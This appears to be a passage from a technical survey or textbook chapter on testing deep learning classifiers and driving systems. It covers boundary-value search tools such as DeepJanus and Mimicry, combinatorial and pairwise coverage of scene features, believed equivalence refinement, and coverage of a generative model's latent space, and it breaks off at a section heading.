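The *required boundary* consists of the inputs at which the correct answer changes, and the *learned boundary*, or decision boundary, consists of those at which the network's answer changes. Dobslaw, de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020), in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, draw the same distinction for ordinary software and define boundary value testing as checking whether the "expected" and "actual" boundaries coincide. The speed function with the mistyped 140 is wrong only at the ten speeds between its two boundaries, 131 to 140, so only a test at one of those speeds exposes the error.

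Suppose someone redraws a 5 in tiny steps until it is a 6. If the network switches to "6" before or after people do, it is wrong on every image between the two switches. If it switches where people do, the images near the switch are hard but reveal no fault. Running the network locates only the learned boundary, so someone still has to decide what each image shows.

### Scoring pairs of inputs

Feldt and Dobslaw (2019), in *Towards Automated Boundary Value Testing with Program Derivatives and Search*, adapt the derivative from calculus to find a program's actual boundaries. For a program *P* and two inputs *a* and *b*, the score is

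(distance between *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*)) / (distance between *a* and *b*).

A high score means that a small change of input causes a large change of output. Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto (2022), in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*, calculate it for a function that turns a number of bytes into readable text. They subtract the inputs and compare the outputs by length, so "99.9 kB" and "100.0 kB" are one character apart:

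| Pair of inputs | Outputs | Output distance | Input distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99,948 and 99,949 | 99.9 kB, 99.9 kB | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99,949 and 99,950 | 99.9 kB, 100.0 kB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99,949 and 99,951 | 99.9 kB, 100.0 kB | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 99,951 and 99,952 | 100.0 kB, 100.0 kB | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best pair has one input on each side of the threshold and no other input between them. Text length is a crude measure of difference. It misses the change from 99.8 kB to 99.9 kB because both have the same number of characters. For other kinds of data, Feldt and Dobslaw suggest a distance based on how well a compression program can shrink two items together.

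The method needs no specification. In their 2020 paper, Dobslaw and colleagues applied it to the date functions of the programming language Julia, which declare a latest possible date far in the future. Starting from that date, they moved forward one day at a time and compared neighboring outputs. The functions returned sensible dates through October 7 of one year, but for October 8 they returned a negative year and a month number in the quadrillions. The researchers could not tell from the search whether this was a bug or an undocumented limit, and they had not yet asked the developers.

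Finding a boundary this way can take a very long time because the score is zero almost everywhere. In the speed function, the output changes in only three of the 65,535 pairs of neighboring inputs. The 2022 tool AutoBVA therefore picks random starting points, takes larger and larger steps until the output changes, and then narrows the gap. This works for numbers, which a search can only raise or lower. But a color image of 224 by 224 pixels can have 301,056 neighbors that differ by one brightness level in one value, and a search can combine these changes in any way.

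A classifier's scores shift gradually as the input changes, which makes the search easier because the scores show whether it is getting closer to a boundary. But a search that maximizes the change in output per unit of pixel distance finds errors caused by changes too small to see, and nearly every photograph has such errors close to it. Testers who want failures that could occur in use have to restrict which changes the search may make.

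### DeepJanus: moving strokes and roads

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, search for these points by changing a description of the input instead of its pixels. Their tool, DeepJanus, traces a handwritten digit as a chain of smooth curves, each with a start point, an end point and two control points. Moving one of these points bends the stroke, and the tool then turns the curves back into pixels. They also tested a simulated self-driving car, describing each road by ten control points. DeepJanus rejects roads that cross themselves or leave a fixed square.

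DeepJanus starts from inputs that the system handles correctly, such as 100 images of the digit 5 or 12 roads on which the car stays in its lane. It makes two copies of each input, moves a point in one copy and treats the two as a pair. In each round, it selects promising pairs, moves a random point in one member of each, runs the system on the changed inputs and keeps the best of the old and new pairs.

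To find pairs of inputs that straddle the learned boundary, DeepJanus gives each member a number that is positive if the system behaves correctly and negative if it fails. For a digit, this is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. For a road, it is half the lane width minus the car's largest distance from the lane center. DeepJanus then multiplies the two numbers, and a negative product means that exactly one member fails. For example, if the correct label "5" leads by 0.15 in one image and trails by 0.05 in the other, the product is −0.0075. If both members pass, the product is positive and shrinks as they come closer to failing, which guides the search toward the boundary.

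DeepJanus also favours pairs whose members are close together and that are far from the pairs it has already found. In early trials that didn't favour distant pairs, the search tended to get stuck in a tiny part of the boundary. The tool stores the pairs in which one member passes and the other fails, and Riccio and Tonella call this collection the *frontier of behaviours*.

They ran the tool on a good and a poor version of each system. The digit classifiers were 99.1% and 84.3% accurate. The good driving network was trained on 30 varied roads and the poor one on a single wavy road. A failing digit counted as valid if a person still read it as the original digit. A road counted as valid if its tightest curve had a radius of at least 47 feet, the minimum in US guidelines for the car's speed of 15 mph.

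| System | Failing frontier inputs checked | Still valid | Average distance of failing inputs from a simple reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, good network | 90 | 69 | 10.60 |
| Digits, poor network | 90 | 82 | 10.33 |
| Driving, good network | 142 | 1 | 57.2 |
| Driving, poor network | 229 | 56 | 55.6 |

With one exception, the good driving network failed only on roads that engineers should not build. The tightest curve on the exception had a radius of 47.4 feet. Nearly all of the learned boundary that this search found therefore lay outside the valid inputs. The result covers only road shape, since every test took place on a clear day on plain asphalt. The good digit network did much worse, because people could still read 77% of the images on which it failed, although they were less sure of their readings than they were for the poor network's images.

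The last column measures how far an input can move from an easy case (a digit in a computer font or a straight road) before the system fails. This distance was larger for the good networks, but only by about 3%, and for the failing roads the difference was not statistically significant. The difference between the versions was much clearer in human judgments. When two people compared a digit from each frontier, both found the poor network's digit easier to read in 77 of 100 comparisons, and both chose the good network's digit in only 4.

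### Mimicry: mixing two labels

DeepJanus needs a description of the input that a program can edit and turn back into an image. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) attributes the invalid inputs from tools of this kind to the lack of a good description. Photographs of sharks or hens have no equivalent of a digit's pen strokes. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) instead use a generative model, which is trained to produce new inputs resembling its training data.

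Their tool, Mimicry, uses StyleGAN, which generates an image from a label and a *code*, a list of numbers arranged in layers. The early layers mostly control shape, the middle ones texture and the last ones color. Mimicry generates an image for the starting label, say a 5, and checks that the classifier under test returns "5". It then looks up the classifier's second-highest score. If that belongs to "6", Mimicry draws a code for a 6 and mixes the two codes layer by layer:

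new code = κ × (code for 5) + (1 − κ) × (code for 6).

Each layer has its own weight κ between 0 and 1, so the result can combine the shape of one digit with the line thickness of the other. A search adjusts the weights to minimize

|*p*₁ − *p*₂| / (*p*₁ + *p*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the classifier's probabilities for the two labels. Probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20 give 0.56, while 0.49 and 0.48 give 0.01, which is almost on the learned boundary. If another label becomes the closest rival along the way, the search can switch to it.

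Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with DeepJanus and with Sinvad, an earlier tool that adds random noise to the codes of a simpler generator. On five datasets, Mimicry's images generally came closest to equal probabilities, though its lead over Sinvad on the MNIST digits could be due to chance. Mimicry also stayed closer to its target boundary. On ImageNet, the starting label dropped out of the classifier's top two for 7% of Mimicry's images and 59% of Sinvad's. Mimicry was much slower, taking about 80 seconds for 15,000 classifier runs on small images, while Sinvad took 3 to 5.

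About 20 people per dataset then said which labels they recognized in the images:

| Images | Tool | Starting label | Second label | Either of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mimicry | 46% | 42% | 88% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 36% | 27% | 63% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 69% | 9% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 47% | 9% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sinvad | 26% | 12% | 38% |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 19% | 6% | 25% |
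| ImageNet | Sinvad | 24% | 6% | 31% |

The classifier is nearly undecided between two labels on these images, so if people clearly see one of the two, the learned boundary differs from the required one. Most of Mimicry's MNIST images can be used this way, but three quarters of its ImageNet images cannot, because people recognized neither label in them. Weißl and colleagues explain that Sinvad mostly blurs an existing photograph, which often stays recognizable, whereas Mimicry mixes two kinds of object into something that may be unfamiliar.

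A later comparison confirmed this weakness. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, which adjusts the generator itself for each test until the classifier returns a chosen wrong label, while penalizing changes to the image. Twenty people judged that 79% of HyNeA's ImageNet images still showed the original label, compared with 29% of Mimicry's. The researchers gave Mimicry HyNeA's goals, so the experiment did not measure how well Mimicry balances two labels. HyNeA also needs the classifier's gradients, while Mimicry needs only its scores.

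### Truncation: more typical images, less variety

Generators often produce implausible images from unusual codes. A common remedy, *truncation*, moves each code *w* toward the average code *w̄*:

*w*′ = *w̄* + ψ(*w* − *w̄*).

With ψ = 1 the code stays as it is, and with ψ = 0.5 it moves halfway to the average. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured what this does to boundary tests. They mixed codes as Mimicry does and collected 25 images per setting that changed the classifier's answer. Two people then decided whether each image was a valid example of its starting label. Diversity in the next table is the average perceptual difference between the accepted images, and the last column relates the accepted images to the number of starting codes the search used:

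| Images | Truncation | Accepted, out of 25 | Diversity | Accepted per 100 starting codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 11 | 0.194 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | ψ = 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 4.4 |
| MNIST | ψ = 0.5 | 17 | 0.143 | 3.8 |
| MNIST | adaptive | 15 | 0.252 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 13 | 0.424 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ψ = 0.6 | 17 | 0.383 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ψ = 0.5 | 16 | 0.338 | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | adaptive | 13 | 0.421 | 5.1 |

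On MNIST, truncation at 0.6 nearly doubled the number of valid failures and reduced diversity by about a fifth. On CIFAR-10, the increase from 13 to 17 is small enough to be due to chance. Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, left little room for improvement because people accepted 23 of 25 images without truncation.

The adaptive setting lowers ψ separately for each starting code, only until the image passes an automatic check. On MNIST, this gave the most varied images and twice as many valid failures per starting code as ψ = 0.6. Codes whose images pass only after some truncation tend to lie near the learned boundary, so a small change is enough to make the classifier fail. The adaptive setting hardly helped on CIFAR-10.

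Merabishvili and colleagues also tried truncation without any mixing, lowering ψ until the classifier's answer changed. On Fashion MNIST they needed only 93 starting codes to find 25 failures, and people accepted all 25. One MNIST image was unreadable at ψ = 1, where the classifier still returned the starting label. At ψ = 0.55 people could read it, but the classifier got it wrong.

Truncation limits a search mostly to typical images, so a network that fails rarely in the search may still fail on unusual ones. A test report should give the truncation parameter ψ along with the number of failures.

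### Why a nearer failure may still exist

Every valid failing input on a frontier is a real fault, and its close passing partner helps an engineer see which change caused it. If the search finds a failure at distance 10 from a reference image, the nearest failure is at most 10 away, but the search may have missed a closer one.

DeepJanus missed some closer failures. Riccio and Tonella also ran DLFuzz, a tool that alters pixels directly, on the same digit networks. For the good network, its failures were on average 9.89 from the reference digit, compared with 10.60 for DeepJanus. Riccio and Tonella take the larger distance as a sign that DeepJanus explores more widely, which is plausible because it rewards variety. The distance therefore depends on the search as well as on the network. DLFuzz's distances did not differ significantly between the good and the poor network, so a tester who used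 only that tool would not have learned which network was better.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) explain in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that finding the exact nearest boundary point is infeasible for deep networks, so their search also gives only an upper limit on the distance. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the nearest point where the answer changes, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and for an ordinary network the changes to the image became visible only after about the 50th direction. The distances depended much more on the training method than on test accuracy, so a tester cannot infer from accuracy which of two networks has boundaries farther from its inputs.

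A proof of local robustness gives a lower limit on the distance from an input to the nearest failure. If a verifier proves that a network's answer is constant within 2 brightness levels of an image, and a search finds a failure at 6 levels, the nearest failure is more than 2 and at most 6 levels away. If the verifier runs out of time, the tester has only the upper limit from the search.

Even many boundary points leave most of the learned boundary unexplored. For the speed function, the pair 130 and 131 fixes the warning threshold. On the utility bill with two inputs, two points fix a straight border. Fixing a flat border in a space of 150,528 color values takes 150,528 points, and a network's decision boundary is not flat. DeepJanus stores pairs at a spacing the tester chooses, but between two stored pairs, nothing in the search limits how far the boundary bends toward the valid inputs.

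## Dividing inputs by described features and testing combinations

A person would describe a street scene by saying that it is dusk, that the road is wet and that a parked van half hides a child, not by listing its 150,528 color values. A tester can divide images by such *features*, each with a short list of values, so that all images with the same value for every feature form a cell. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that this is risky because people analyze a scene by its meaning, while a network has learned correlations between pixels. The conditions that make the network fail may therefore not be ones that a person would think of.

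### From a scene to a list of values

In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues work through the steps for a scene in which a child crosses the road in front of a car. They list ten features, including the time of day, fog, the state of the street, the sky, and the person's pose and contrast with the background. The values of these features can be combined in 11,520 ways.

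Next, the tester rules out impossible combinations. Gladisch and colleagues assume that a wet or icy street always shows reflections, which removes 2,304 combinations and leaves 9,216. A program then selects the combinations to test. Gladisch and colleagues used the open-source tool PICT, which selected 21 tests that together include every possible pair of values. One of these tests might be a child on foot in high contrast on a cloudy, dry day without fog.

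Each selected combination still needs an image. Testers can render one in a simulator or send out a driver with a camera. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) describes another method, which inserts the feature values into a sentence and has a text-to-image model draw the result. If the images already exist, someone has to label each one with its feature values before the tester can find which combinations are missing.

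### The arithmetic of pairs and triples

Ten features with four values each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. *Combinatorial testing* covers only the combinations of values within each group of *t* features. The *t-way coverage* of a test set is the share of these combinations that appear in at least one test. With *k* features of *v* values each, there are C(*k*, *t*) ways to choose *t* features and *v*ᵗ ways to set them, so the ten features above have 45 × 16 = 720 pairwise combinations.

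With ten features of four values each, a single test covers 45 pairs of values, one for each choice of two features. Covering every pair takes at least 16 tests, because any two features have 16 pairs of values and each test can cover only one of them.

| Features combined (*t*) | Combinations to cover | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 720 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 |
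| 6 | 860,160 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Covering all pairs of values of four-valued features takes at least 16 tests. Sixteen tests are enough for at most five such features, so ten features need somewhat more. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, suggest allowing two to three times the minimum.

The number of tests needed to cover all pairs of feature values grows very slowly with the number of features. Gladisch and colleagues described roads and lanes by 15 features with 1.8 trillion combinations, and 420 tests covered all pairs. Adding road friction, with four values, raised the number of combinations to 7.4 trillion, but a new set of 420 tests was still enough. When they kept the original tests, which all had normal friction, they needed 63 more.

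The saving over random selection is smaller. For the scene with the child, 21 randomly chosen combinations missed about 28 of the 321 possible pairs on average, and 50 missed about three. A hundred usually covered them all, so careful selection needs about a fifth as many tests. This matters if each test requires a test drive, but hardly matters if a simulator produces thousands of images overnight. Random selection does worse in real driving than in this experiment, which drew all values equally often, because some conditions are rare and a camera car may wait months for an icy road.

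### Why small combinations catch most software faults

Testing pairs or triples of features is enough only if few failures depend on more features at once. The evidence that few do comes from ordinary software. Kuhn and colleagues, at the US standards institute NIST and at NASA, counted how many conditions had to hold together for a failure to occur. If a microwave oven fails only at high power with the timer at 20 minutes, that failure has a count of two.

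The researchers examined 342 medical device recalls. For 109 of them, the reports were detailed enough to count the conditions that triggered the failure, and testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of those flaws. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. The researchers also examined 329 error reports from a NASA data system. Across all the software they reviewed, the largest number of conditions needed to trigger a failure was between four and six.

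On NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, tests covering all pairs of factor values detected over 80% of two kinds of planning error but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six factors, but cautions that even these tests may not find every defect.

These counts depend on equivalence classes. For a continuous input, Kuhn and colleagues divide the range into classes and rely on the uniformity hypothesis within each one. They also assume that the failure occurs whenever its conditions hold, which is reasonable for code because a branch that mishandles high power at 20 minutes does so every time.

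### Whether perception models fail the same way

The assumption is doubtful for a trained network. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that a model learns from repeated examples, so both the presence and the frequency of a combination in the training data matter. In a pilot study with classical machine learning methods, they found that uneven frequencies could raise or lower performance, and that adding data did not always help.

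*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides a direct test of small *t*. Wan and Wang gave 1,500 questions to four vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They altered the images in five ways, such as blur, and the wording in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 20 image changes, 20 text changes and 400 combinations of the two. Because they ran all 400 combinations on every question, they could check what any smaller test set would have missed.

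For the two Qwen models in the study, 26–29% of the questions that passed all 40 single changes failed under at least one combination. In one example, neither slight blur nor slightly garbled characters changed the answer alone, but together they changed it from "Black" to "Brown". The same question passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, so testing only the most severe cases would have missed the failure.

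Wan and Wang treated the kind and strength of each change as four features. Covering all pairs of their values takes 25 tests, which found 53–57% of the questions that failed under at least one of the 400 combinations. Running the 25 strongest combinations found 65–68%, and running those that had most often caused failures in other models found about 80%. About 90% of the recorded failures recurred when Wan and Wang ran them again, so some may be noise.

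Pairwise testing did poorly here because no combination of changes reliably causes an error. Fewer than 0.6% of the answers to combined changes were wrong, so an affected question failed under fewer than ten of the 400 combinations on average. The microwave's failure depends only on its two settings, but whether a blur and a misspelling cause an error here also depends on the photograph and question, which are not among the four features.

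The study covers small models and artificial changes, so it does not establish how often pairs of weather and lighting conditions cause failures in a car's camera system. No count comparable to NIST's seems to exist for such systems. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that earlier uses of combinatorial testing on neural networks aimed at diverse inputs and coverage, and did not model how combined changes affect behavior. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) had already criticized researchers for proposing coverage criteria for driving situations without evaluating how many faults those criteria find.

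Combinatorial tests can find faults. *ComOpT* (2021) used them to choose simulated traffic situations for the Apollo driving software and found cases where the car hit crossing pedestrians or could not make a simple right turn. But finding faults this way does not show that a system that passes tests of all pairs will handle the remaining combinations.

### Coverage of real image collections

The best-known measurements of pairwise coverage measure datasets rather than failures. Gladisch and colleagues analyzed Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs with every object marked by people. They treated each of its 34 object labels as a feature that is either present or absent, which gives 2,244 possible pairs of feature values. The 2,307 training images they analyzed covered 89.8% of the pairs, and the 464 validation images covered 82.9%. In a larger driving dataset, 10,557 images covered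 96.4% of the pairs for 38 labels.

A missing pair is not always a gap in the data. In the Cityscapes training images, the labels for the camera car, for areas outside the region of interest and for license plates had the same value in every image. These three labels account for about 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs. Object labels such as "bus" also give little information about rain or darkness, and Gladisch and colleagues used them only because detailed descriptions were not available.

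In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018), Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka also made coverage depend on the number of images of each combination. Experts assign each value a weight, and the weights determine how many images a combination needs to be fully covered. For example, if rain and pedestrians each have weight 3, the dataset needs nine rainy images with pedestrians.

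Cheng and colleagues demonstrated their tool on a front-car detector, describing each image by six features: the weather, the curve of the road, the number of lanes, the lane in use, whether there was a car ahead, and whether there was an oncoming car. These features have 96 combinations and 70 pairs of values from different features, one of which is impossible because a road with one lane has no second lane. Starting from five arbitrary images, the tool proposed six more to cover the remaining pairs and rendered them in a driving simulator. One image was enough for each pair because Cheng and colleagues had weighted all values equally.

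### Comparing training data with test data

Coverage can also indicate where a model has to deal with something new. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure for comparing datasets. If *S* is the training data and *T* the data in use, it is

(number of *t*-way combinations in *T* but not in *S*) / (number of *t*-way combinations in *T*).

The result is 0 if the training data contain every combination and 1 if they contain none. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) gives a small example in which a dataset describes an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl by whether the animal has hair, bears live young, and lives in the ocean or the woods. The four animals cover 10 of the 12 possible pairs of feature values. A penguin would add one new pair, an ocean animal that does not bear live young. The dataset already contains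 its other two pairs, so the result is 1/3.

Lanus and Freeman report that a model trained to classify aircraft in images from Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, while a model trained on the northern images did not lose accuracy in the south. The northern images covered 10% more of the pairs of feature values in the southern images than the southern images covered of the northern pairs. When researchers retrained a model with a few images from the new area, choosing images with combinations missing from the original training data worked better than choosing the same number at random. On a modified set of handwritten digits, accuracy was also higher for test images whose combinations all appeared in the training data.

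The usefulness of combinatorial coverage depends on which features are chosen. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) reports that it also depends heavily on the dataset. To find out which features matter, researchers have left one combination at a time out of the training data, trained a new model and checked whether it did worse on images with that combination. For aircraft in satellite images, the resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both missed aircraft and false alarms. The season affected only missed aircraft, and the satellite's maximum viewing angle affected neither. This method takes many training runs and can test only features that someone has already listed.

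### Labels from vision-language models

Labeling weather, road surface and dozens of other features by hand is slow, so developers have begun to use vision-language models to do it. *EventDrive* (2026) used one to describe the visibility, weather, time of day, road surface and traffic lights in driving images, and built test questions from the descriptions.

In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) examined how well such models recognize the conditions that define where an automated car may drive. They collected ten images for each of 232 conditions, from road markings to types of precipitation, and tested four models on them. The best instructions defined the conditions, asked the model to reason step by step and divided the task among five specialist roles, such as a sign expert and a weather expert.

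Each image had only one official label, so this test measured recall, the share of images in which the model found the labeled condition. It did not count conditions the model reported wrongly. The images were also easier than those from a camera car, because the researchers chose clear examples, mostly in daylight. They added a second experiment on street photographs that also measures false reports.

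False reports matter most for coverage, because the gaps testers look for are rare combinations. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images show snow at night, and a model labels all ten correctly but also gives that label to 1% of the others. About 110 images then have the label, and about 100 of them show something else. A tester who picks one of the 110 to test snow at night will most likely run the wrong test and record the combination as covered. Errors also add up over many features. If a model labels each of ten features correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it labels all ten correctly for only about 60% of the images.

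### Searching within each cell

A tester who has described the features can also search each cell for its worst input. DeepHyperion, a tool published by Zohdinasab, Riccio, Gambi and Tonella in 2021, arranges inputs on a map whose axes are measurable features, such as the boldness and slant of a handwritten digit. It repeatedly changes inputs and keeps the one in each cell that fails or comes closest to failing. The map then shows developers which kinds of digit cause failures or near-failures.

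A tested cell without failures is stronger evidence than a single passed test, because the search looked for inputs there that make the network fail. Like DeepJanus, though, the search may have missed a failure. A cell may be empty because no input can have its combination of features, or because the search didn't reach it.

### Cells that last until a test disagrees

Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, accept that experts can only guess which inputs a network treats alike. They call a division *believed equivalence* as long as no test contradicts it. Let *f* be the network and *evl* a function that judges its output, for example as right or wrong. The network demonstrates believed equivalence on a test set if, for any two tests *a* and *b* in the set:

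if *a* and *b* have the same value for every feature, then *evl*(*a*, *f*(*a*)) = *evl*(*b*, *f*(*b*)).

The uniformity hypothesis is a similar claim about every input in a class. Believed equivalence covers only the tests already run, so a tester can check it, but it implies nothing about images that haven't been tested.

Cheng and Yan give two bounds on the number of tests. If each of *m* features has at least *S* values, testing every full combination takes at least *S*ᵐ tests. For 50 features with two values, that is 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. If each feature has at most *S* values, C(*m*, *t*) × *S*ᵗ tests are enough to cover every combination of *t* features. For pairs of the same 50 features, this gives 1,225 × 4 = 4,900 tests, and a good selection needs far fewer because each test covers many pairs.

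The drawback of the second bound is that tests rarely share a cell. A set of 25 tests that covers all pairs of ten four-valued features occupies at most 25 of the 1,048,576 cells, usually with one test in each. Believed equivalence can fail only when two tests in the same cell disagree, so with at most one test per cell it holds automatically, however badly the network behaves.

In Cheng and Yan's example, experts believe that a network will detect the vehicle ahead in all images with sunny weather and a straight road. Then, on a sunny, straight road covered with snow, the network misses a white vehicle. This result differs from those of earlier tests with the same feature values. If the developers decide that the network is at fault, they change it. Otherwise they change the features, either by splitting an existing value, for example to separate white vehicles from others, or by adding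 a new feature, such as snow on the road.

Either change can reduce the coverage already achieved. In the example with ten features, suppose the tester splits one value and only the new image falls in the new half. That half has to appear with all four values of each of the other nine features, making 36 pairs. The new image covers nine of them, and three more tests can cover the rest.

But a finer division can always remove a disagreement, as Hamlet and Taylor pointed out for ordinary programs. Cheng and Yan's proof uses a feature that has one value for all the old tests and another for the new one, so the feature only marks the failing image. "Snow on the road" is useful because it also applies to images that nobody has taken yet, but it takes more tests to find out whether snow is the true cause of the failure. Splitting the cell does not repair the network, which still misses white vehicles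 in the snow.

For networks with a few numerical inputs, Cheng and Yan automated the splitting. One network steers a car to keep it in its lane, using six numbers such as its sideways speed and its distance from the center of the lane. The researchers sorted its output into five classes from strong left to strong right. Each input started as a single interval, and the program cut an interval whenever two tests in the same cell gave different outputs:

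| Tests | Intervals for the six inputs | Resulting cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28, 14, 13, 5, 2, 1 | 50,960 |
| 10,000 | 31, 17, 13, 11, 6, 2 | 904,332 |
| 80,000 | 41, 22, 18, 15, 16, 3 | 11,689,920 |

Cheng and Yan report that the number of cuts grows slowly after 40,000 tests, which they attribute to most new tests agreeing with the old ones. But the number of cells grows much faster than the number of tests. All 80,000 tests together occupied at most 0.7% of the final cells, and a new test in an empty cell has no earlier test to disagree with. Some of the apparent stability may therefore come from cells that are too small to hold two tests. The division also depends on the order of the cuts. When the program started with the last input instead of the first, the interval counts after 1,000 tests were 1, 3, 9, 12, 16 and 3.

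### Same features, different answers

Described features meet two of the three requirements for a useful division. A person can decide which cell an image belongs to without consulting the network, and covering pairs of feature values keeps the number of tests small. However, described features do not ensure uniform behavior within a cell. Two copies of a photograph, one shifted by a pixel, have the same weather, time of day and pedestrian, but ordinary networks sometimes give different answers for them.

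One test per pair is therefore weak evidence. If a network fails on 5% of images with rain at night, it will pass a test on one random image of this kind 95% of the time. A tester needs 59 such images for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Testing every pair of values this thoroughly for ten four-valued features raises the minimum number of tests from 16 to 16 × 59 = 944. Cheng and colleagues' weights allow for such repetition, but experts set them by the importance of each combination, and the network may fail often on combinations the experts did not expect to be a problem.

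Features missing from the list are harder to deal with. Suppose nobody lists snow on the road, and 2% of street photographs show it. A set of 25 photographs chosen to cover all the listed pairs has about a 60% chance of containing no snowy road, and the report will still show 100% coverage. With rendered images the chance is close to 100%, because a simulator draws snow only if someone specifies it. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues propose filling gaps in datasets with synthetic images, which works for the gaps that a tester knows about.

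Willers and colleagues expect lists of features to be incomplete. After writing a list, they suggest examining the raw data for kinds of images it has missed, for example by sampling from the features that a generative model has learned by itself. Testers can also look for missing features by collecting the network's errors and checking what they have in common.

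## Dividing the latent space of a generative model

A tester who lists features by hand can forget one, such as snow on the road. With a generative model, the tester doesn't need a list, because the model learns from its training data how images vary. The model produces each image from a code, and the set of all possible codes is its *latent space*. If the codes are short, a tester can divide the latent space into cells instead of dividing pixel space.

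A generator's code can be much shorter than the images it produces. In *CIT4DNN*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on driving-simulator images with 153,600 color values each, and only 23 dimensions of its code carried information about the image. Researchers expect such short codes to be enough because real images seem to occupy a low-dimensional surface within pixel space, an assumption known as the manifold hypothesis. Generators also save work because, as Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) point out in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, photographs of real scenes are expensive to collect and hard to sample at random.

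### From a code to an image

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. For each code dimension, the encoder maps an image to a normal distribution, given by a mean and a standard deviation. The decoder turns a code drawn at random from these distributions back into an image. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, and keeps the encoder's distributions close to the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After training, a tester can draw a code from the standard normal distribution and decode it into a new image. The encoder also gives the code of any existing image.

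A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) trains its generator against a second network, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The basic design has no encoder. StyleGAN, the generator in Mimicry, converts a random code into a separate list of numbers for each of its layers.

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, often guided by a text prompt. The starting noise is the code, but it has as many numbers as the image, or typically thousands in models that work on a compressed version. A space with that many dimensions is too large to divide into useful cells, so the methods for dividing latent space have mostly used VAEs.

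Researchers disagree about how good VAE images are. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) cites results in which recent VAEs beat GANs on measures of realism. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) still considers VAE images low in quality and prefers StyleGAN.

### Coverage of the cells

To measure the coverage of an existing test set, a tester trains a VAE on the training images, divides each latent dimension into intervals and uses the encoder to find the cell of every test image. To create tests, the tester picks latent codes from the cells to be covered and decodes them. Filters or human checks should remove unusable images before the rest go to the network under test.

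Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, define *manifold combination coverage* for *d* dimensions with *k* intervals each as

(number of cells with at least one test) / *k*ᵈ.

The method divides each latent dimension into intervals that hold equal shares of the training images. In a demonstration with two dimensions of ten intervals each, 45 handwritten digits covered 34 of the 100 cells. The researchers had deliberately left out every 2 and 6, and decoding latent codes from the empty cells showed that these digits were missing.

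They also used the measure to select tests for nine networks. They went through a large pool of labeled images in random order and kept an image only if it reached a new cell. On MNIST digits, 7–8% of the selected images exposed an error, compared with 11–12% of randomly chosen ones. On CIFAR-10, the two methods did about equally well. On real driving images, where the pool differed considerably from the training data, 31–65% of the images selected by manifold coverage exposed an error, compared with 16–17% of randomly chosen ones. But for all nine networks, choosing the images on which the network was least certain exposed more errors than manifold coverage did.

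Covering every cell is infeasible for longer codes. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa calculate that several of their datasets would have about 10⁸¹ cells, so their method, Input Distribution Coverage, measures the *t*-way coverage of the intervals instead.

It also leaves out dimensions that carry no information. One example is a VAE with six code dimensions, trained on dSprites, a set of 64-by-64-pixel images of simple shapes. Changing one dimension at a time moved the shape sideways, moved it up or down, resized it, rotated it or turned it into another shape. The sixth dimension had no visible effect. Counting its intervals would reward tests that differ only in noise.

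### Why the cells lie on a shell

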